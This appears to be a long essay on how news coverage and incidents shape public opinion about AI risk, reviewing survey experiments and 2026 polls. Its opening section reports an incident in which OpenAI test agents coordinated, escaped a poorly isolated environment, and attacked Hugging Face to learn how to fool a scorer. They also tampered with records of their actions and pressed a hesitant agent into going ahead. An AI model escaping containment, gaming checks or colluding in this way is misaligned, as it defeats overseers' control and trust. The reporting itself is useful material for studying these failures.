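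The best account of the scale is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used data that the company supplied. Their totals are approximate because they had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

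Accounts of the motive changed over the summer. OpenAI first wrote that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but that they believed an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

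Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. None of these accounts describes a machine that wanted freedom or hated its makers, and in this respect the agents resemble Russell's coffee robot.

The agents also did not have to persuade a human guard to let them out. The closest thing to a gatekeeper conversation was between two agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one had concluded that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but it went ahead after another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data.

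TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* mentions three similar incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained access to real organisations' systems. It also mentions separate cases in which OpenAI's models went beyond the intended limits of test environments run by other companies.

### Whether the set-up was to blame

A sceptic can reply that the test environments were faulty, so these incidents don't prove that isolation is impossible. Much of the evidence supports this. The TechRadar article, by a manager at the security company Forescout, explains that in some of the incidents a configuration error had left a route to the internet open, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

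OpenAI's environment was not completely closed either. The models needed to install software for their work, so the company gave them access to an internal service that was connected to the internet, and they got out through it. OpenAI also had monitoring software but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. One internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what that meant.

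The incident doesn't refute the strictest form of the argument, since a computer with no connection of any kind would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face. But it counts heavily against the looser form, that a competent company can contain a system while still getting useful work out of it. OpenAI had tested this environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Like the clerk in the imaginary hospital, the connection they used was there because the system could have done much less without it. The comparison with germs is weakest here, because an agent that found a gap could tell the others.

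Better isolation is only part of the remedy. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. A stronger barrier would have stopped the agents, but so would training them to give up on an impossible task. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that OpenAI had never seen any of its models solve, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made that measurement itself, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's safeguards.

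OpenAI has since built more isolated environments and further restricted internet access. It acknowledged in its July announcement that the stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". A competitor that leaves more connections open can work faster, but it could lose that advantage if its own agents escape.

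## What reading or hearing about AI danger does to opinion

Most people who know about the break-in at Hugging Face learned of it from the news. Several research teams have run survey experiments with texts about AI to find out how such stories affect opinion. One team tried to settle an old complaint about warnings of extinction.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Researchers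 interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. Zador and LeCun said much the same in *Scientific American* in 2019, without offering any evidence.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for such distraction in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent.

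Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Across the three experiments, the questions covered how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in the June one. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point while the rest stayed put. On a ten-point scale in June the rise was 0.31, but that result could more easily have been due to chance.

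The extinction headlines did not reduce concern about present harms. In February they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms, by 0.18 points. In June the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

One result does fit the complaint. In the May experiment, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a test that wrongly confirms a false hypothesis one time in twenty would confirm three or four of them even if all were false. After they corrected for the number of tests, the dip narrowly missed the usual threshold for a reliable result (0.051, where the limit is 0.05). That near miss alone would be a poor reason to dismiss the dip, but in the larger June experiment, which used the same question, the difference was 0.11 in the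 opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The dip was probably a fluke, though a small distraction effect remains possible.

In June, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, and that the two would matter about equally if they happened. Judging them equal is strange if the catastrophe is the end of humanity, but it resembles the earlier finding that people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

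These experiments answer the complaint about readers, but not the similar complaint about institutions. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased software. A minister with time for one AI bill has to choose between harms, as does an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget, even if they worry about all of them. The House of Lords was talking about policymakers, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Allaham and colleagues found that few of the news articles they counted mentioned existential risk, which is some reassurance about editors but not about ministers.

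### Longer articles, for and against

Five headlines give a reader little to think about. Palm and colleagues used whole articles in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Hou and colleagues, whose later experiment this section also covers, cite it.

In May 2024, Palm and colleagues showed about 3,000 American adults a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group answered the questions immediately, while the others first read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including education. In the article on benefits, AI tailors lessons to each pupil, while in the one on risks, pupils may never learn to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers.

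Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. Readers of the hostile article gave ratings 0.80 points lower than the control group, and readers of the favourable article gave ratings 0.40 points higher. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points among readers of the hostile article and rose by 0.24 among readers of the favourable one. Palm and colleagues print the same two figures for a question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a mistake. The hostile article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one had no clear effect.

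The hostile article therefore moved opinion about twice as far as the favourable one. People may give more weight to bad news, or the hostile article may have been better written. It mostly described things that could go wrong in schools, hospitals and workplaces, so the result doesn't show how 400 words about extinction would affect opinion. Each article also made several arguments, so it is impossible to tell which ones readers found convincing.

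The comparison with the control group is flawed because Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The two article groups may therefore have kept only their more patient members. This matters less for the comparison between the two article groups, where the gap is largest, at 1.2 points.

A single sentence of warning changes opinion much less. In an experiment published in 2021, Bingaman and colleagues told some Americans that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read this, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read neither praise nor warnings.

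A German experiment suggests that an article's subject matters too. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 people, most of them employed, a newspaper article about robots that share a workspace with factory staff. The article consisted of a headline and three to five sentences. In one version the robots would reduce serious injuries by 30 per cent, and in another they would increase them by 30 per cent. Other pairs of articles concerned job security and workers' freedom to make their own decisions.

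Readers noticed the slant and rated the negative articles as far more frightening, but opinions of the robots barely differed between the groups. On a scale of 100, readers of the negative articles rated the robots' overall value at 56.8, and readers of the positive ones rated it at 60.0. The groups differed by only 2 points on perceived benefits and by 5.6 points on perceived risk, although the printed risk averages make sense only if a high number means that people felt safe.

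Entman had cautioned that a frame in a text may have no influence on its readers, and this experiment comes close to demonstrating that. People can find an article alarming and still think roughly what they thought before about the machine it describes. The researchers measured participants' trust in robots before they read an article, and that trust predicted how risky they found robots, whichever article they read. All participants read either a positive or a negative article, so the experiment doesn't show whether the positive articles reassured people or the negative ones worried them.

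Telling people that AI is advancing quickly also seems to have little effect on their opinions. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment by Menon and Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Those who read about rapid progress in language models expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

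This is a problem for campaigners who hope to answer "not yet" with a graph of recent progress, because someone may accept the earlier date and still see no reason to act. One possible explanation is that a date is only a small part of a frame in Entman's sense. It leaves out what will go wrong, who is responsible and what anyone could do about it. The hostile article in the experiment by Palm and colleagues described specific harms, and its readers did want more regulation. But this explanation is a guess, because the two experiments used different questions about different subjects.

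### Human-like wording and frightening articles

Critics of AI coverage often object to its vocabulary. When a chatbot outputs a made-up fact, for example, journalists write that it "hallucinates", which suggests that the program has experiences. The critics argue that such language makes people overestimate what AI can do. If they are right, a newspaper could correct some of its readers' fears, or their misplaced trust, just by changing its wording.

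Hou and colleagues tested this on Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers edited each text into two versions with the same content in different words. Nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers kept only those who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

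They analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much better one explanation predicted the results than another did. Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 80 per cent of the time, and you toss it ten times. A loaded coin gives exactly eight heads about 30 per cent of the time and a fair one about 4.4 per cent, so eight heads give a Bayes factor of roughly 7 in favour of loading. Five heads give a factor of roughly 9 in favour of a fair coin. Seven heads give a factor of only 1.7 in favour of loading, which is too weak to decide between the two without more tosses.

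Bayes factors are useful here because they can provide evidence that something has no effect. An ordinary significance test can only fail to find an effect, which may just mean that the sample was too small. A Bayes factor also shows when the data are too weak to support either conclusion, usually when it is below about 3.

Hou and colleagues compared the effects of human-like and plain wording on 13 opinions about AI. For 12 of them, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it is good for society, the results favoured no difference. The result was inconclusive for whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

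Vocabulary may still matter. The researchers point out that an effect too small to detect in their sample could still be important across a whole country, and might build up over years. Participants in 2026 had also been reading and hearing about machines that think for a long time, and eight pages of careful prose may be too little to undo that.

Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) did find an effect of wording in Germany. In one of their two experiments, 862 people read a news-style article about AI, and describing AI in machine-like terms increased their trust in it. The findings may differ because the studies asked different questions. Bilandzic and Bürger studied trust in AI as a source of scientific information, rather than beliefs about whether AI will harm society. A reader might well trust facts more from a machine than from something that sounds like a person with opinions.

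Explaining what AI is may work better than avoiding certain verbs. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) tested several definitions of AI. Two of them made participants more likely to describe AI as detecting patterns in data and less likely to describe it as conscious. However, only 21 per cent of participants said their understanding had changed, and people who repeat a definition minutes after reading it may forget it within days.

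Hou and colleagues also tested whether reading could change opinions at all within one session. They gave a separate group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, the 97 people in this group who passed the reading test had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37).

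The larger number means that there was almost certainly a change, but it does not measure the size of that change. In the same way, a thousand tosses could prove beyond doubt that a coin is biased even if it lands heads only 60 per cent of the time. The evidence suggested that the articles had little or no effect on how much people blamed the users or developers of AI, or on their overall expectations about AI replacing human work.

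The experiment was inconclusive on loss of control, the subject closest to the off switch, so it doesn't show whether frightening articles make anyone doubt that the switch would work.

The result on safety testing is also weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the first question were whether tests can catch a faulty brake controller, and the second whether they can stop criminals from using a chatbot, confidence would fall whatever participants read in between. Comparing the 97 with the other 718 people in the study, who answered the same questions after neutral texts, would have dealt with this problem, but the main analysis compares the 97 only with their own earlier answers. Their worse opinion of AI's effect on society is more reliable, because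 that question had the same wording both times.

Limited evidence suggests that fear affects language, rather than the other way round. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and those who had read the frightening articles used more human-like terms the second time. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7 for it and elsewhere call a factor of 2.9 weak.

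### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would work best for campaigners. The paper is by Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra of Blue State and Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs worked best, those about children did nearly as well and more consistently, and those about existential risk did worst.

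The four researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to "mobilise" people, for example to sign a petition or contact a politician, but they did not observe anyone doing either. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Participants therefore saw each message three or four times on average, in varying combinations. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each message.

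This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, so it is good at separating messages that they would rate "quite compelling" if asked about each one separately. Ruth, the bus driver who believes in the danger but worries more about her rent, might find all four messages convincing and would still have to mark one as the least compelling. A low score means that people preferred other messages. It doesn't show that the message had no effect on them, let alone that it put them off the subject. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, where nobody had to choose between themes, extinction headlines did raise concern about extinction.

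Three messages are also little evidence for judging a whole theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have scored about average. The extinction theme might likewise have scored higher with better messages, although it came last or second to last in most population groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

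The message about jobs scored as the most compelling of the 18, but it may not lead people to protest. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues want public pressure for AI regulation, partly in the hope of reducing the risk of extinction. They propose campaigning on present harms, and expect some of the resulting laws, such as compulsory testing before release, to help against the worst dangers too. They admit this is uncertain, since politicians might stop at parental controls for chatbots. Their message test can't show whether the plan would work, because it measured which worry appeals to people, not which laws would follow.

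Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends raising catastrophe last rather than leaving it out. Engagious, a message-testing company, held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial as they listened. It reports that a case for safety rules appealed to all four groups when the speaker began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face incident and finally to future catastrophes.

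The incident may be useful because it is a real event that resembles the warnings. But reactions in a focus group don't show what the same people would think a week later or how they would respond to an opponent. The message also described the OpenAI model as "engaging in deception", which needs some qualification because the agents had rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More careful wording might have drawn a weaker reaction.

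### An evening at Harvard

All of these studies used short texts, and most tested one side of the argument at a time. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University heard a longer case that AI threatens human extinction, along with objections to it. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may be better able than other machines to understand what people value, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

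Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Their main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys.

They were not a typical audience, since their average estimate on arrival was already 50.5 per cent and 93 per cent of them agreed with the one-sentence warning of 2023. By the end the average had risen to 56.9 per cent. The median moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, which makes the change look three times as large, because the median can only move by whole bands. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one at the end and six gave a lower one.

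People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The experts may have already heard the arguments and had answers to them, but two people are too few to show a trend.

The evening had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these changes the arguments caused. Some people change their answers when they are asked a hard question twice. Others may have felt awkward about sticking to a low number just after hearing a speaker argue that everyone might die, though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would exaggerate the talk's effect.

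The organisers could have dealt with most of this by inviting twice as many people, randomly assigning half to hear the talk a week later, and surveying both halves twice in the first week. If the half still waiting for the talk had also moved up by six points, the arguments would not have caused the rise.

Newcomers shifted more, which is some evidence that the arguments mattered, because the arguments were new to them. But newcomers also have the least settled opinions, and almost anything might move them, including the mood of the room. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only at the end, so someone who arrived thinking she knew a fair amount might have decided, after an hour of unfamiliar arguments, that she had known only a little.

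### How large the changes are, and whether they last

The studies used different scales, but one can express each change as a share of the full range of its scale:

| What people read or heard | Compared with | Change in opinion | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five extinction headlines | No headlines | AI more able to cause catastrophe | 3–7% |
| 400 words on AI's risks | A definition of AI | AI's effects on daily life worse | 13% |
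| 400 words on AI's benefits | A definition of AI | AI's effects on daily life better | 7% |
| A few sentences against workplace robots | A few sentences in their favour | Robots less valuable | 3% |
| An hour on extinction at Harvard | The same people beforehand | Extinction or similar more likely | 6% |

These changes are modest. The largest came from a 400-word article about schools, jobs and hospitals, but it was much longer than the headlines, and the questions covered the same subjects as the article. The hour-long Harvard talk about extinction did not change opinions more than the article did, though the comparison is unfair because the talk's audience already agreed with the speaker and had less room to change.

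The strongest evidence is on whether a text describes harms or benefits. In several experiments by separate teams, texts about harm from AI worsened people's opinions of it, and texts about benefits improved them. The evidence on human-like wording comes mainly from one careful American experiment, which found next to no effect on opinions about AI's place in society. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction and found messages about jobs and children more compelling. These two results come from quite different methods, which makes it more believable that people take nearer dangers more seriously, but neither shows that warnings of extinction backfire.

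Much less is known about the effect of reading about AI danger for years. All these researchers asked their questions within the same session or evening, so any change in opinion could have vanished by the next morning. Repetition might make the change last, or it might bore people, so the long-term effect can't be found by simply multiplying the short-term one. If every five extinction headlines added a lasting 0.25 points, a reader in the middle of a five-point scale would reach the top after 40 headlines. Plenty of people have seen more than 40 and remain unconvinced, so the effect must fade, shrink with repetition or be counteracted by articles that argue the opposite.

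The control groups in these experiments had already been exposed to coverage of AI danger. By 2024 they had lived through the extinction warning, the magazine covers and the arrival of chatbots. An experiment can measure the effect of one more article. To learn how the rest of the coverage has affected opinion, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, send articles to a random half of them, and keep asking questions after the articles stop.

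## 2025 and 2026: coverage and opinion as incidents became public

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares presented at Harvard six months later. They argue that developers grow an AI through training instead of writing it line by line, so nobody can be sure what it will pursue. They think a superintelligent machine would probably pursue something that leaves no room for people. Their argument directly challenges the belief that AI does only what its programmers tell it to do.

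Jacob Aron reviewed the book for *New Scientist* under the headline "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". The review gave its verdict before its argument, as the Sophos post of 2017 had. *The Guardian* headlined its review "how AI could kill us all". A reader who saw only the two headlines would have learned that people disagreed about extinction, but not why.

### Videos and a poll of readers

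Explainer videos can reach far more people than book reviews. SciShow, an American YouTube channel with millions of subscribers, released "We've Lost Control of AI" in autumn 2025. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, sponsored the video. A few months earlier, the channel AI in Context had dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which companies race to hand their research over to AI systems. In one of its two endings, the systems kill everybody. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to choose careers in reducing such risks.

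Both videos stress loss of control, and campaigners paid for both. The funding doesn't make them inaccurate, but it does make them poor evidence of how worried science communicators themselves are. In "AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel" (2025), the team at the German animation channel Kurzgesagt described a problem closer to its own work, which was that AI research tools had supplied made-up facts that other videos might repeat as true.

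The magazine Live Science asked its readers that September whether people should let AI surpass human intelligence and escape human control. According to its article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46 per cent of the 1,787 respondents wanted to stop AI development now, and 30 per cent wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Only 9 per cent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5 per cent thought AI would never reach that point.

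These readers chose to answer, and the magazine had just published an article that asked whether people could stop AI "before it destroys us". Worried readers had more reason to respond, so the figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Part of the headline on the results was "Readers believe it's too late to stop the progression of AI", although the most popular answer was to stop it immediately. The headline came from the comments, where most people did think it was too late. A few commenters dismissed the fear. One wrote that every new technology has its naysayers and "often the crackpots". Another pointed out that people had once made dire predictions about electricity, but weakened the comparison by adding that most of them had come true.

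### Which dangers the news covered

No large count of news coverage from 2025 and 2026 is available yet, but two studies published in 2025 describe coverage from January 2022 to October 2024.

In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among articles that reported some negative effect of AI, 9.1 per cent in right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks, compared with 6.8 per cent in left-wing outlets. Outlets at either political extreme reported most kinds of risk more often than centrist outlets did. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risks most often, in 9 per cent of articles, and African outlets least often. Economic harm appeared in about a quarter of all the articles.

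The same team looked more closely at six countries, among them the United States, Britain and India. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, again had a language model do the sorting, and this time it agreed much better with their own hand-sorted sample. American outlets differed considerably by politics:

| Articles that mention | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
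|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |

The right-wing column is based on fewer than 500 articles, about 6 per cent of the American sample. Articles in the same category can also differ greatly in content. Right-wing outlets wrote about a government that might use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets wrote about AI that might promote far-right conspiracy theories. Outlets on either side could therefore cover misuse while blaming the other side.

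When covering failures of AI systems themselves, outlets on the left tended to stress weakness, such as safeguards that users could easily break, while those on the right more often wrote about dangerous abilities, mass harm and extinction. Somebody who reads mainly about chatbots that fail has good reason to distrust the companies, but may find it hard to believe that the same technology could become too powerful to control.

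In a third study, João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed the tone of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their argument. Magalhães and Smit found less simple hype than critics of journalism often claim. All three newspapers portrayed AI as a drama involving governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared it with nuclear weapons or climate change. They presented AI's arrival as unavoidable, with only its course still undecided.

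Magalhães thinks that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable and giving too little space to people who wanted to resist. A study of texts can't establish this, since it doesn't measure who gained from the coverage. But inevitability is a frame in Entman's sense that leaves out a remedy. A reader could finish such an article convinced that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons and that nobody could do anything about it.

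### The polls of September and October 2026

By the middle of September 2026, Americans had heard about the break-in at Hugging Face and then about a series of warnings from people in the AI industry. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed with him. Several pollsters began surveys within days.

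Public First, a London company, asked 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17 per cent called this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

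For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, while 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

In an autumn poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many more saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers (73 per cent), eliminate many jobs (65 per cent) or leave people unable to make decisions without it (62 per cent).

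The three questions differ, but the answers are fairly consistent. Between 33 and 38 per cent of Americans chose a strong answer, such as "high risk", "very concerned" or at least "significant". Adding those who chose a milder answer brings the total to 63 per cent in the *Politico* poll and 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's. About a third of Americans therefore seems to regard extinction through AI as a serious danger. Another quarter to a third accepts that there is some danger, and between a fifth and a quarter largely rejects it. Rethink Priorities estimated that a similar share, 26 per cent, disagreed with the extinction warning in 2023.

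In the ABC poll, 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40 per cent of Democrats. This is surprising because the studies of news coverage had found that right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks slightly more often than left-wing ones. However, the coverage is older than the poll, and many people read neither kind of outlet. Republicans may also have followed their party's president, who plays the danger down. A count of what newspapers print is therefore a poor guide to what their likely readers believe.

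Other pollsters asked about control rather than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though they are also optimistic about the scientific advances AI might bring. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. They gave protecting workers about the same priority, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October. Like the poll in which 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch, this question measured whether people wanted a safeguard, not whether they thought they already had one.

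How many Americans think AI is bad for society depends heavily on the question. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 per cent a positive one, so half gave no clear verdict. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, 42 per cent called it good, and almost nobody abstained. Both shares were higher in the ABC poll because people with mixed feelings had to pick a side, whereas the Reuters/Ipsos poll let them say their feelings were mixed.

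The research company Russian Field and the website Naked Science polled 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reported that 18 per cent called the fears definitely justified, 41 per cent fairly justified and 31 per cent exaggerated. The newspaper put the total who considered them justified at more than 60 per cent, but its figures add up to 59, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

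The two countries showed opposite age patterns. In Russia, 68 per cent of people over 60 thought the fear justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the Associated Press poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those 60 or over, so youth by itself evidently doesn't make people trust AI. The American pattern may have more to do with work than with runaway machines, since *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) links young people's rising concern to jobs.

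### One poll under several headlines

The *Politico* poll is a good example of how much a headline can do without misstating a number. The risk levels add up to 63 per cent if "moderate" counts and to 37 per cent if it doesn't. One editor could write:

> Most Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity

And another:

> Fewer than four in ten Americans see a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity

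Both are true. A third editor might report that more Americans consider the risk moderate, very small or non-existent (48 per cent of respondents) than consider it significant or worse.

All the news outlets here chose the larger total. The Express Tribune rounded 63 per cent up to "about two-thirds". *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), from the left-wing news site Common Dreams, gave the exact figure but described a judgement about risk as fear. Landymore's headline on the website Futurism went furthest by using the word "terrified", although the published questions did not measure that emotion. Someone can think there is a moderate risk of a house fire without being afraid of one. In June 2023, most Americans agreed with the extinction warning, but two-thirds worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

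It is hard to decide whether "moderate" should count, because people can agree on a probability and describe it differently. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour both put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at one in a hundred. Ruth calls this a moderate risk because she would never board a bus with those odds, while her neighbour calls it very small because it almost certainly won't happen. The larger total includes Ruth but not her neighbour. "Moderate" was also the middle option, which people with no firm opinion often choose. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe suspected that this happened in their 2018 survey. The fairest short summary would give both totals.

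The outlets also framed the remedy differently. Common Dreams opened its article with Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, stressed that both sides had the same fear but disagreed about what to do. It also cautioned that a belief isn't true just because the public holds it, which is correct and applies equally to polls that find the public calm.

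Chapman University's annual fear survey produced a similar misunderstanding. Its 2026 list put two fears about AI in the top ten "for the first time", and the headlines suggested a sudden rise. But *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, from the Greek news site Gazzetta, mentions that the researchers had added questions specifically about AI that year, so these fears could hardly have appeared on earlier lists. The interviews also took place in April, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

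### Whether the incidents changed opinion

To find out whether opinion changed, a pollster has to ask the same question again. Few did so, and most of the questions about extinction were new in September. These are the main exceptions:

| Question | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
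| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023) | 52% (published August 2026) |

The Quinnipiac polls are the clearest evidence against the idea that the incidents changed public opinion. The earlier figures come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March release with the same title as the September one, based on a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly chosen adults. The share who expected more harm than good rose 11 points in the year before that poll, then fell two points over a summer full of bad news. That fall is well within the margin of error, so there was no measurable change over the summer.

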